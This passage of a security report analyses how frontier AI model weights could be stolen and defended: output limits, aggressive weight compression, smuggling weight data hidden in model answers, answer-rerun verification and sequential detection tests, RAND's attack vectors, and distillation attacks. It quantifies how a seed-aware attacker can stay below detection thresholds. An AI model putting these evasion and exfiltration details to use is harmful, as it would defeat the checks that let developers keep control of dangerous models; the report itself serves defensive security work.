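$$T=\frac{S}{r},$$

where *r* is the permitted output rate and *S* is the effective size of the weights, the smallest amount of data from which someone could rebuild a useful model. In the simplest case, *S* is the full size of the file and the thief uses the whole allowance.

RAND gives several figures for SL3 servers on which researchers may run any code, and for a 1 TB model they don't agree with each other. The goal is to release less than 1 percent of the weights a year, or 10 GB. A server capped at 400 KB an hour meets it:

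$$400 \text{ KB} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx 3.5 \text{ GB a year},$$

which is 0.35 percent of the model, so a full copy would take 285 years. (RAND equates this rate with about 100 bits per second, but it is about 110 bytes per second, nearly nine times as much.) RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month to use as they wish. A single researcher could then take out 12 GB a year, which already exceeds the goal. If 50 accounts have this allowance, as in RAND's example, they could release 600 GB a year between them, and the whole model in 20 months.

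A quota for each person or machine therefore protects little unless the company also caps the total. If each of the 6,250 loaded copies in the earlier serving example could send out 400 KB an hour, together they would release 1 TB in under 17 days. Keeping the weights in a few locations with few exits makes a shared cap easier to enforce.

At SL4, RAND allows outgoing data equal to 5 percent of the weights' size a year but counts data sent over every network connection between a protected setup and the outside world, including those that serve users. Hardware has to enforce the cap, for instance through cables that can't carry more. RAND does not say whether several setups share the 5 percent. If each had its own allowance, 20 setups could together release a full copy every year.

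SL5 sets a fixed limit of 50 GB a month on data leaving the isolated network in any form, including on discs. Over a year, that is equivalent to 60 percent of the weights of a 1 TB model, and a model would have to be 12 TB for the share to fall to 5 percent. Other safeguards make theft harder than this limit alone would. The SL4 cap on network connections still applies, several people must review and approve anything that leaves, and each disc or drive may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Even so, a company with a 1 TB model should set a monthly limit much lower than 50 GB.

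### Why the effective size is smaller than the file

A thief doesn't need an exact copy of the weights, and a 4-bit version is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit file. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each token. RAND thinks stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND recommends treating a model's effective size as at most a tenth of its file size, so at most 100 GB for a 1 TB model.

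Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further a thief could compress a model than a company would. Companies need compressed models to run cheaply, which restricts the methods they can use, but a thief can accept a file that doesn't work until someone unpacks and retrains it. The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount used to create it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model compressed to the same size with a standard method designed for running models scored 23.5 percent, no better than guessing. A model that started from random weights and was given the same retraining also scored at chance, so the compressed file must have preserved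 most of the knowledge.

Compressing a larger model, Qwen2-7B, to about 1.5 bits per weight gave worse results. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining, and a well-funded thief could afford more. The paper also reports that compression of up to 100-fold is possible, but the evidence is much weaker. The weights of Llama-3-70B stayed numerically close to the originals at 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction, but the researchers did not run full evaluations of the compressed model. These measurements suggest that larger models may well be easier to compress, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would still perform well after such compression.

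The table shows both results for a 1 TB model. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 shrinks the model about 14-fold, to 72 GB, and 100-fold compression would shrink it to 10 GB.

| Limit | Output per year | Time to steal 1 TB | Time to steal 72 GB | Time to steal 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 21 years | 2.9 years |
| SL3 goal, 1% a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 7 years | 1 year |
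| SL4, 5% a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 17 months | 10 weeks |
| 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each, or the SL5 ceiling of 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 6 weeks | 6 days |

RAND's tenfold margin was close to the compression researchers have demonstrated, and the SL3 goal still works well against that much compression, but the looser limits do not. A 17-month delay might satisfy a company worried about competitors, who would get an outdated model, but it is much less reassuring if the model could help someone build a weapon.

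A company can respond by tightening the limit. For the theft of a 10 GB file to take ten years, the limit would have to be 1 GB a year, or 114 KB an hour. Downloading the 16 KB vector from the honesty experiment would still take under nine minutes, but 50 researchers sharing that allowance would have to plan their downloads carefully.

Changing the weights themselves seems less promising. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this increased the amount of data a thief would need to steal by only 3 to 10 percent. They also examined a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, but found that an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement. A hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made worked better and survived further training, though they did not test it against deliberate removal. The watermark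 also only helps to trace a model after the theft.

### Serving the public

The legitimate output considered so far has been small, but a popular service sends out far more. RAND's SL4 limit would let a 1 TB model release 137 MB a day. If the average user reads ten pages a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, each needs about 30 KB, so the model could serve roughly 4,600 people.

Redwood Research's 2024 proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argues that a company might still be able to serve the public under a strict limit. A developer usually trains its best model on about 20 tokens per weight. If it expected the model to generate far more tokens than it was trained on, it should have spent more on training. So the number of tokens a top model generates in its lifetime may be roughly equal to the number of its weights, or perhaps ten or a hundred times larger. Many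 of these tokens don't have to leave the building, including the model's private reasoning and discarded draft answers.

The company could then compress the answers. It would keep the strong model in an inner data center and put copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both there and in an outer data center that serves users. The weak model predicts what the strong one will write. Where the prediction is good, the inner data center needs to send almost no data, because the outer one can reconstruct the text with its copy of the weak model.

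The post's example is GPT-6 (then years away) writing a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. If that text compresses to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, it comes to 10 TB, compared with an estimated 100 TB for the compressed weights. At 1 bit per token, the output would be as large as the model. Redwood's small experiment got below 1 bit, but the results suggested that reaching 0.1 would take additional measures. The author, who does not claim to be a security expert, guessed that there was about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense. The first estimate depends on usage figures that only the companies have.

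Later work has improved the compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduced chatbot answers to about 9 percent of their original size without losing a word, by using small add-ons trained on the topic of each conversation. Asking the model to rewrite its solutions more concisely reduced them to 3 or 4 percent. In the paper's most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the large model's replies, one bit each, leave the protected system. On problems that Claude Opus could solve and the smaller Claude Haiku could not, this method let Haiku get between 23 and 72 percent right on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

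The ten-bit result is less impressive than it sounds, because Opus had the correct solutions in front of it when it replied, and Haiku did nearly as well on several benchmarks when it answered its own questions. On grade-school math problems, Haiku fixed 19 percent of its failures alone and 23 percent with Opus's help. On competition math, it did better alone. The ten bits evidently did not carry most of what makes Opus valuable, and the researchers did not test open-ended work such as writing or advice.

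Even this much compression is not enough by itself to protect a very large service. If a model gives a billion answers a day at ten bits each, 1.25 GB leaves every day, and the 72 GB file could get out in 58 days. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and the company compresses it to 9 percent of its size, about 187 GB leaves every day, and the file could get out in nine hours.

These times assume that the thief controls every outgoing bit and can collect them all, which is very unlikely. The answers go to customers, so a thief has to pose as many customers or intercept their traffic. The data must also look like normal answers. Brown and colleagues estimate the output available to a thief as

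$$r = E \times N \times s,$$

where *E* is the data each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls and *s* is the share of the data that can carry something hidden. They assume 200,000 accounts, 0.2 percent of a service with 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of 10 percent. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights and a text-only service, the theft takes 6,000 days, or 16 years. If the thief compresses the weights 32-fold, it takes 188 days. With one image per user per day as well, the times fall to 118 days and less than four.

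If the company has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief who uses only text has a 0.25 percent chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83 percent chance with it. The daily figure is invented, and the model leaves out the risk that a more active thief is easier to catch. But the example does show that compression lets the thief finish sooner, which gives the company fewer days to notice.

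It also shows how much depends on *E*. Thirty minutes of video at ordinary quality is about 1.1 GB, more than RAND would allow a researcher in a month. If separate software produces the images or speech, a company can run that software outside the protected system and let only text cross the boundary. This doesn't work for a model that generates the video itself.

A reader of the forum version of Redwood's proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, objected that a thief could spread the stolen data across all users' conversations. At 128 stolen bytes in each of a billion sessions a month, the thief would have all of a 640 GB model in five months. The reply conceded that the method requires total output to be similar in size to the weights.

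### Checking answers for hidden data

If a company can't reduce its output enough, it can try to reduce the part a thief can use to smuggle out weights. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes a simple filter that looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. This would catch someone sending weights as strings of numbers but could miss a thief who hides data in the choice between equally natural words.

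*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking a model's answers by generating some of them again. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, but the software derives the random choices from a number called a seed, so an honest server given the same prompt and seed should produce almost the same answer. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample. If a thief has changed words in an answer to encode data, the rerun won't match it.

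The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In the researchers' experiments, more than one token was possible at about 2 percent of positions, and a thief can hide data by choosing between them. If the checker would accept *k* tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and three bits for eight. Adding up these limits gives an upper bound on the leak, however the thief encodes the data.

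For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the bound on leaked information was below 0.5 percent of what unchecked answers could carry, with fewer than 1 percent of honest tokens wrongly flagged. For a 1 TB model with 1,000 GB of output a day, this would raise the minimum time for a theft from about one day to more than 200. But up to 5 GB a day could still leak, so a thief who compressed the weights to 72 GB could in theory finish in about two weeks.

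Checking takes fairly little compute because the trusted server already has the whole answer and can examine all the tokens in parallel instead of generating them one by one. It also doesn't need to check every answer. It is harder to make sure that nobody has tampered with the server or the logs, and that attackers can't predict which answers will be checked. The server also needs its own copy of the weights, which adds one more place to guard. Checking a sample afterward doesn't prevent a leak unless the company holds answers back until they pass.

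The 2025 study left open how a company should turn many slightly suspicious tokens into an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the most obvious rule, raising an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The rule missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seeds, and it gave false alarms on nearly every stream of honest answers, so a security team would soon have ignored it.

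Their alternative collects evidence over many answers. The score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(A-q),$$

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets the size of the step. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. If the server is honest, these changes cancel out on average, and the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, where the alarm goes off. Allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent no matter how long the test runs, as long as the prompts and software stay similar to those used for calibration. (The full version runs seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity, and averages them.)

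This test caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. A thief who knows the seeds can confine the changes to near-ties, where honest servers' outputs also differ. Against this thief, the test always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers for Qwen3-32B, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers vary more.

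At that undetected rate, a thief who could collect every answer from the imagined service, which gives a billion answers of 1,000 tokens a day, would have the 72 GB file in 19 days. A thief who could collect only 0.2 percent of the traffic would need 26 years. The defense therefore depends at least as much on how many accounts a thief can run as on the quality of the checking. It offers almost no protection for small secrets, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about nine answers.

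### Why experts disagree about output limits

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" over whether output limits work and what they cost. RAND doesn't say which systems they had in mind, but judging by the figures, each side could be right about different systems.

The case for limiting outgoing data is strong where researchers study a model and take away summaries. The limit is simple enough for a company to enforce with a slow cable and several independent meters, as Redwood suggests. It works even against attackers who have defeated every other defense, so the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats it as the last barrier when monitoring has failed. Most other defenses against a state depend on someone noticing an attack.

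The sceptics have the stronger argument when it comes to mass-market services. A limit low enough to make theft impractical would force a company to turn away nearly all its customers. A limit high enough to keep them would have to be combined with output compression, checks on the answers and control over fake accounts, and an attacker can partly defeat each of these. Limits would also hinder companies that train a model across several sites. Exchanging a full set of updates for a 500-billion-weight model can mean moving a terabyte, which would take 20 years under RAND's SL4 allowance.

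A company can keep its most capable model for internal use, behind a strict limit on outgoing data, and serve the public with a weaker one. It then gives up the revenue from its best product, at least for a while. This approach doesn't help if the weaker model is dangerous enough to need the same protection.

Both RAND and the SL5 draft warn that the method depends on models staying large. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per weight. If a model that small became dangerous, a researcher could smuggle it out in four months without exceeding RAND's personal allowance.

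## Which attacks does the measure stop, and which does it leave open?

Access lists, storage rules and interfaces each block particular ways of stealing weights. Going through RAND's 38 attack vectors, the methods that can bring a thief closer to the weights, helps show how much these measures cover together. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods in real operations, though mostly against targets other than AI models.

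### The 38 vectors, one by one

The table applies the measure as RAND describes it for SL3. The vectors and categories are RAND's, but the sorting is this report's own. A vector counts as narrowed if the measure leaves an attacker clearly fewer people or places to try, or removes something the attack relies on. Each narrowed vector is listed under the part of the measure that narrows it most. The sorting covers only how a thief reaches the weights, so it leaves out output limits, which work regardless of how the thief got in.

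| RAND's category | Narrowed by fewer people | Narrowed by fewer copies | Narrowed by interfaces | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | – | Software flaws with an available fix | – | Known flaws without a full fix; single unknown flaws; unknown flaws in large numbers |
| Misusing real logins | Deceiving staff; guessing passwords; finding exposed passwords or keys; moving from a minor account to a powerful one | – | – | – |
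| Undermining the access system | – | – | – | Weak encryption or login methods; planted backdoors; flaws in its code; stolen master secrets |
| Going around the main defenses | – | Wrong settings; extra copies; neglected ways to log in | – | – |
| AI-specific attacks | – | – | Prompts that make a model run code; model extraction | Flaws in AI software; tampering with AI software or hardware at its source; distillation |
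| Unusual access to data or networks | – | Eavesdropping | – | Reaching isolated networks; side channels |
| Physical access | Planted USB devices; staff devices outside the office | Direct access to servers | – | Defeating locks and cameras; opening secure hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Suppliers | Vendors with access to information | – | – | Services and equipment; outside code |
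| Human intelligence | Bribery and persuasion; extortion; planted job candidates | – | – | Pressure on the company; access approved by its leaders |
| **Total: 38** | **10** | **6** | **2** | **20** |

The measure narrows 18 attack vectors and leaves 20 unchanged. It closes almost none of those 18 completely, since an attacker could still bribe someone at a company that limits access to 20 people.

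Several placements are debatable. Removing forgotten research servers helps against software flaws that already have a fix, because those servers are the machines most likely to miss updates, though regular updates are the more obvious defense. Eavesdropping is in the copies column because researchers who stop copying weights between servers leave less traffic to intercept, but a microphone that picks up a password would work as well as before. Planted USB devices are in the people column because fewer employees would have a computer through which an attacker could reach the weights.

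Three of the unaffected vectors involve AI software or other outside code. If researchers worked only through reviewed functions, their own tools would run on separate machines, and a flaw in those tools would no longer expose the weights. But training and serving need much of the same software, and a thief could attack it there. Moving these three vectors to the interfaces column would lower the number of unaffected vectors from 20 to 17. Counting the three debatable cases in the previous paragraph as unaffected would instead raise it to 23.

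Model extraction reconstructs weights from a model's answers, and a badly designed research interface can make it easier. Assuming reviewers do their job, the measure narrows this attack. The measure also relies on isolated networks, and attackers can target the isolation itself. One of RAND's experts said that tests of classified networks, which should have no outside connection, found about 300 unintended communications a year.

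The measure helps against some physical attacks but not others because they depend on different weaknesses. An intruder who tries doors until one opens has fewer chances after a company closes its worst-guarded sites, but a team prepared to overpower guards can still attack any site that remains.

### Why the count is not a share of the risk

The measure affects 18 of RAND's 38 attack vectors, but this does not mean it removes 47 percent of the risk. RAND counts deceiving an employee and a military takeover as one vector each, although the first happens every day. The total also depends on how finely RAND divides each category. Treating the three unaffected kinds of software flaw as one would have reduced the number of unaffected vectors from 20 to 18 without making any weights safer.

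Most vectors are only one step in a theft. An attacker might use an unknown software flaw to get into the office network and then need the login of somebody with access to the weights. The measure does nothing about the first step but makes the second harder, so it can stop a theft that began with a vector it does not affect.

Attackers can switch methods. RAND warns that different categories of attack can provide independent paths to the weights, and that extra protection against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. Suppose an attacker has a 70 percent chance of success through bribery and a 90 percent chance through a supplier. An attacker who tries both has a 97 percent chance that at least one works. If the measure cuts the chance for bribery to 7 percent, the attacker still has a 91 percent chance of success.

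### What still gets through

The machines that train and serve a model must hold its weights, and they run a great deal of software. An attacker can exploit a flaw in that software without help from anyone on the access list. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. RAND found market prices for zero-days between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and cites a 2017 study in which the median one stayed hidden from outsiders for five years. AI hardware has such flaws too. In January 2024 researchers revealed one called LeftoverLocals, which let a malicious program read private data from a graphics chip's memory, possibly including model weights.

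Compromised suppliers also get around the access list, because the company installs their products itself. The SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a widely used network management product, affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments, including the Pentagon. In December 2022, attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a standard library for AI research, with a malicious one that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. SL3's rule that code with access to the weights should be simple and use little outside software reduces this danger, but no AI company makes all its own chips, drivers and libraries.

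Data centers remain exposed to physical attacks. RAND describes a robbery in Chicago in which attackers incapacitated a guard and took server equipment. It was the fourth break-in at that site in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. With fewer locations, a company can afford more guards at each, but each is also a more valuable target. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it helps less against someone who plants a device that records passwords or keys the next time an authorized person logs in.

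The access system matters more as the list gets shorter, because the measure depends on that system to tell the 20 authorized people from everyone else. Many companies leave part of this job to a specialist such as Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. In 2022, a group called Lapsus$ breached Okta through one of its vendors and gained access to 366 companies.

Experts told RAND that even in well-protected systems, some people in operations or legal departments can have "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys, for use in a crisis or to comply with the law. RAND was especially worried about these accounts because they bypass many other defenses and some of the people who hold them know little about security. A company that caps access at 20 people should include everyone who holds such an account in that count.

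### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. The earlier example assumed a service that produces a billion answers a day. For that service, 16 million answers are 1.6 percent of one day's output, so an output limit strict enough to stop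 this kind of attack would also stop the service from operating.

The six Chinese companies that US agencies accused in September sent requests to US developers directly, through cloud providers and through resellers that hide who is asking, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also used proxies to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. If a US developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The companies particularly wanted the models' written reasoning, from which a student model can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

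Developers can make distillation harder by limiting what an answer reveals. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. These restrictions apply the same principle as a narrow research interface, but to customers. However, Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, and the resulting models may not get worse in proportion to the drop in data.

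Protecting a model's weights still matters even if rivals can imitate the model this way. Distillation takes chips and engineers to train the new model and produces only an approximation, while a thief gets the original. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use prevents outsiders from distilling it, but still has to protect the weights from theft.

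The objection is stronger for models already on sale. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Someone who wants a particular dangerous ability may not need an exact copy of the model. Restricting access to the weights of a model already on sale therefore does more to protect the company's investment than to protect the public.

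### What changes for each class of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the full RAND study (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), scores each attack vector for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single attempt has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points to that range, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores assume an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't steal them.

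Combining these scores with the sorting above gives the following counts.

| Attacker class | Scored above 1 | Of these, narrowed | Of these, unaffected | Scored 4 or 5 | Of these, narrowed | Of these, unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| OC5 | 38 | 18 | 20 | 29 | 16 | 13 |

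**Amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2).** The measure limits almost every attack an amateur can attempt, as well as the two methods most likely to work for a lone professional, which are deceiving staff and attacking outdated software. But ordinary good security also protects against most of these attacks. RAND expects SL2 to stop most OC2 attackers without any cap on access, so the measure probably adds little against these two classes at a company that has reached that level.

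**Insiders and criminal groups (OC3).** The measure has its greatest effect here. Bribery and extortion each score 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, and both work better when many employees can open the files. Employees who can use the weights only through an interface are closer to well-informed outsiders, because they have to defeat a technical barrier to steal the weights, and most people with a grudge don't have the skills to do that.

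The measure leaves criminal groups more of their options, since it doesn't affect five of their likely vectors: single zero-days, flaws in AI software and three kinds of tampering through suppliers. A group that gets in through one of these may still land on a machine with no access to the weights. It would then have to move to a more powerful account, a step RAND scores at 5 for this class of attacker. Having fewer such accounts makes that step harder.

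**Ordinary state operations (OC4).** States have the same routes, plus many zero-days. RAND considers an attacker with 50 zero-days a different kind of threat from one with two, because monitoring software and a few layers of defense may stop only the one with two. It also points out that once a state has paid to develop a method, using it again costs little. The measure can remove some cheaper options, such as finding one willing helper among 1,000 employees. The state may then have to use a valuable zero-day and risk exposing it.

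For this class, the measure matters most as preparation for other defenses. RAND's SL4 requires a company to shrink the attack surface until its staff can review, monitor and test all the critical parts, often by hand. It also requires four independent layers of security. Nobody could review thousands of research machines that closely, so a company has to cut access and copies first, and most of the work of meeting the standard comes after that.

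**Top-priority state operations (OC5).** The measure leaves 13 likely vectors untouched, including armed break-ins and pressure on the company's leadership. Some of the vectors it narrows remain dangerous. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for a criminal group, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A planted employee might need years to join a group of 20, but RAND assumes these operations can last years. The scores also assume the attacker is a foreign state. RAND says protecting weights is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations at home. A cap on access offers little protection against a government that can order the company to lift it.

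The scores are rough, especially for states, and an attack with a low score is still a threat because attackers can try more than once. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: the five AI-specific ones, plus deceiving staff and guessing passwords. The score for distillation already looks out of date. In 2024 it implied a 20 to 40 percent chance of success for criminal groups and ordinary state operations, but within two years companies were using distillation on an industrial scale.

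### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Restricting access to the weights does little to protect the methods used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the RAND exercise for "algorithmic insights", such as a better model architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a trick that makes a model run faster. They found 44 attack vectors, including six that were not in RAND's study of weights. Among these are reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning secrets from former employees and drawing them out in conversation. The 20 participating experts ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They also thought even OC1 attackers could use several of the methods, because these depend on staff mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

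A cap of 20 or even 100 people would be hard to apply to knowledge of a model's architecture, because researchers need it to improve the model and engineers need it to make the model run efficiently. Output limits don't help either, because the secret may be tiny. A server limited to 400 KB of output an hour could send out a one-kilobyte description in nine seconds, and an employee who knew the secret wouldn't need the server at all. Some participants in the study thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, a central part of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

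Such ideas can be worth more than a model to an attacker able to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years behind needs eight times as much computing power for the same result. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains until others discover something better, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. A criminal group without the chips to train a large model would still prefer the weights, but a state with its own AI industry might prefer the method. Tighter protection of the weights would give such a state another reason to target the researchers.

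Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main defense, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. They set out five levels of protection for insights, matched to the same attacker classes. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

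This interferes with research more directly than moving a file behind an interface does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A company could reasonably choose different levels for the two assets, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its methods. Protecting the weights also protects the methods a little, because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

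## What does restricted access cost in research speed?

Putting the weight files behind an interface slows down some kinds of research, but a lot of research never involves the files and is unaffected.

### Which work needs the weights

Losing access to the files doesn't slow work that needs only a model's answers, and researchers can do most fine-tuning and reinforcement learning through a training interface. Losing access causes difficulties for people who examine, repair or reshape the model itself, because they often load the files onto a machine they control. The popular software for debugging and interpretability doesn't meet any of RAND's three interface designs because it exposes the full weights.

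| Research task | What it needs | Effect of restricting the files |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and prompting | Text, sometimes token probabilities | None |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A training interface | Small for standard methods; a new method may need a new function |
| Interpretability | Numbers from inside the model, sometimes the weights | Large until the company rebuilds its tools |
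| Debugging | Any number in the model, at short notice | Large, because nobody knows in advance which number matters |
| Compression | Every weight | Moderate; the work can run on a protected server, but the result is a new copy and has to stay there |
| Low-level performance work | The model's dimensions, and the real weights for some tests | Small to moderate |

In some of these jobs, people use the real weights mainly because they are available. An engineer trying to speed up matrix multiplication on a chip can usually test with random numbers, because the values hardly affect how long a multiplication takes. Random numbers don't work when the speed depends on the model's behavior. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the real weights determine which parts of the model each token uses, and therefore which chips are busy. The engineer then has to test on the real model, but not at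 every attempt.

It is less clear how much interpretability research needs the files. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said some people think certain kinds of interpretability work require reading a lot of the weights freely, but he called this contested. The honesty experiment described earlier required reading and changing numbers from one layer, but not having a copy of the weights.

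### Three requests a week

A simple example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, each of whom makes three requests a week that need somebody's approval, and each request stops their work for 30 minutes. The company loses

$$200 \times 3 \times 0.5 \text{ hours} = 300 \text{ hours a week},$$

or 3.75 percent of a 40-hour week. That is like losing seven or eight researchers. If an interface handles 90 percent of the requests without anyone's approval, 60 requests remain and the loss falls to 30 hours, or under 0.4 percent.

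The second figure is optimistic because it holds only if the remaining requests are no slower than the others. An interface handles routine requests first, and those were probably quick to approve anyway. Suppose that 540 of the 600 requests take ten minutes each and the other 60 take three and a half hours each. The total delay is still 300 hours, but automating the 540 quick requests, which are 90 percent of all requests, saves only 90 hours, or 30 percent of the delay.

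The interface also takes time to build. Ten engineers working for six months would spend 10,400 hours on it, and two more might have to maintain it, at a combined 80 hours a week. Even if the interface saves the full 270 hours a week, the company needs just over a year to make up the time spent building it. A company with 20 researchers would save only 27 hours a week, less than maintenance takes. On these assumptions, a company needs about 60 researchers for an interface built only to reduce waiting to be worth maintaining. Smaller companies would do better to buy one or accept the delays.

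This is one way strict security can favor large companies. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, that overly strict standards could keep smaller developers out of the market and slow innovation even at well-funded companies.

### Costs that don't show up as lost hours

A researcher waiting for approval can work on something else, so the company may lose fewer than 300 hours, but the result still arrives later. Suppose an experiment needs ten corrections before it works, and each takes 20 minutes to write and run. With raw access, the researcher finishes in three hours and 20 minutes. If a reviewer takes four hours to look at each correction, the experiment takes 40 hours longer, a full working week. RAND concedes that the security reviews at SL3 may cause "a significant delay".

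Restricted access slows debugging most because each fix depends on the result of the last one. Under RAND's SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical failure in a system that customers rely on.

Restricted access will prevent some experiments entirely. Suppose a researcher has a hunch with a 2 percent chance of saving 40 hours of work, which is an average saving of 48 minutes. If the experiment takes 20 minutes, it is worth running. If the researcher must also wait half an hour for permission, it takes 50 minutes and is no longer worth running. The company's records would show no delay, because nobody made a request. Researchers who must justify each experiment in advance will probably also prefer ones that are easy to justify, which may not be the ones they would learn the most from.

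Tools need rebuilding too. Nevo gave the example of a researcher who wants to see a chart of a statistic about the weights. At the output limit he mentioned, 100 bits per second, a 100 KB image would take more than two hours to leave the server. If the server sends only the numbers behind a chart with 50 bars, and the researcher's own computer draws it, the transfer takes 16 seconds. This change is easy, but somebody has to make it for every tool that assumes data can move freely. RAND's limits on outside software also mean researchers can't just import a convenient library.

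New data can also be slow to arrive. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires everything from outside to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. A person must then review anything the software flags. A researcher who finds a useful public dataset in the morning might not be able to use it that day.

The rules against sending large amounts of data between sites could slow research more than all of this. If a company's chips are split evenly between two data centers and it can't train one model across both, its largest training run can use only half the chips and will take about twice as long. The company could run a second project at the other site, but that doesn't help if its plans depend on one very large model.

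Restricting access also makes the company depend on a few people. Under the SL5 draft's rules on escorts and two-person presence, two people must be on duty all 168 hours of the week for researchers to have access at any hour. That is 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs at each site, not counting cover for vacations and illness. With fewer staff, work that requires access has to stop whenever two of them aren't on duty.

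The effects on hiring and culture are harder to measure. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from the protected areas and allows windows only where safety codes require them. At SL4, RAND recommends that a company occasionally test its employees' integrity. Some researchers will accept these measures as part of important work, but others have offers from companies without them. Access can also become a mark of status, and people who lose it may feel that the company distrusts them. If a company handles the cuts clumsily, it could create some of the resentment that makes insiders dangerous.

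### What evidence exists

No AI company appears to have published a measurement of how much restricted access slows its research. The available evidence is mostly complaints, expert opinion and comparisons with other kinds of secrecy.

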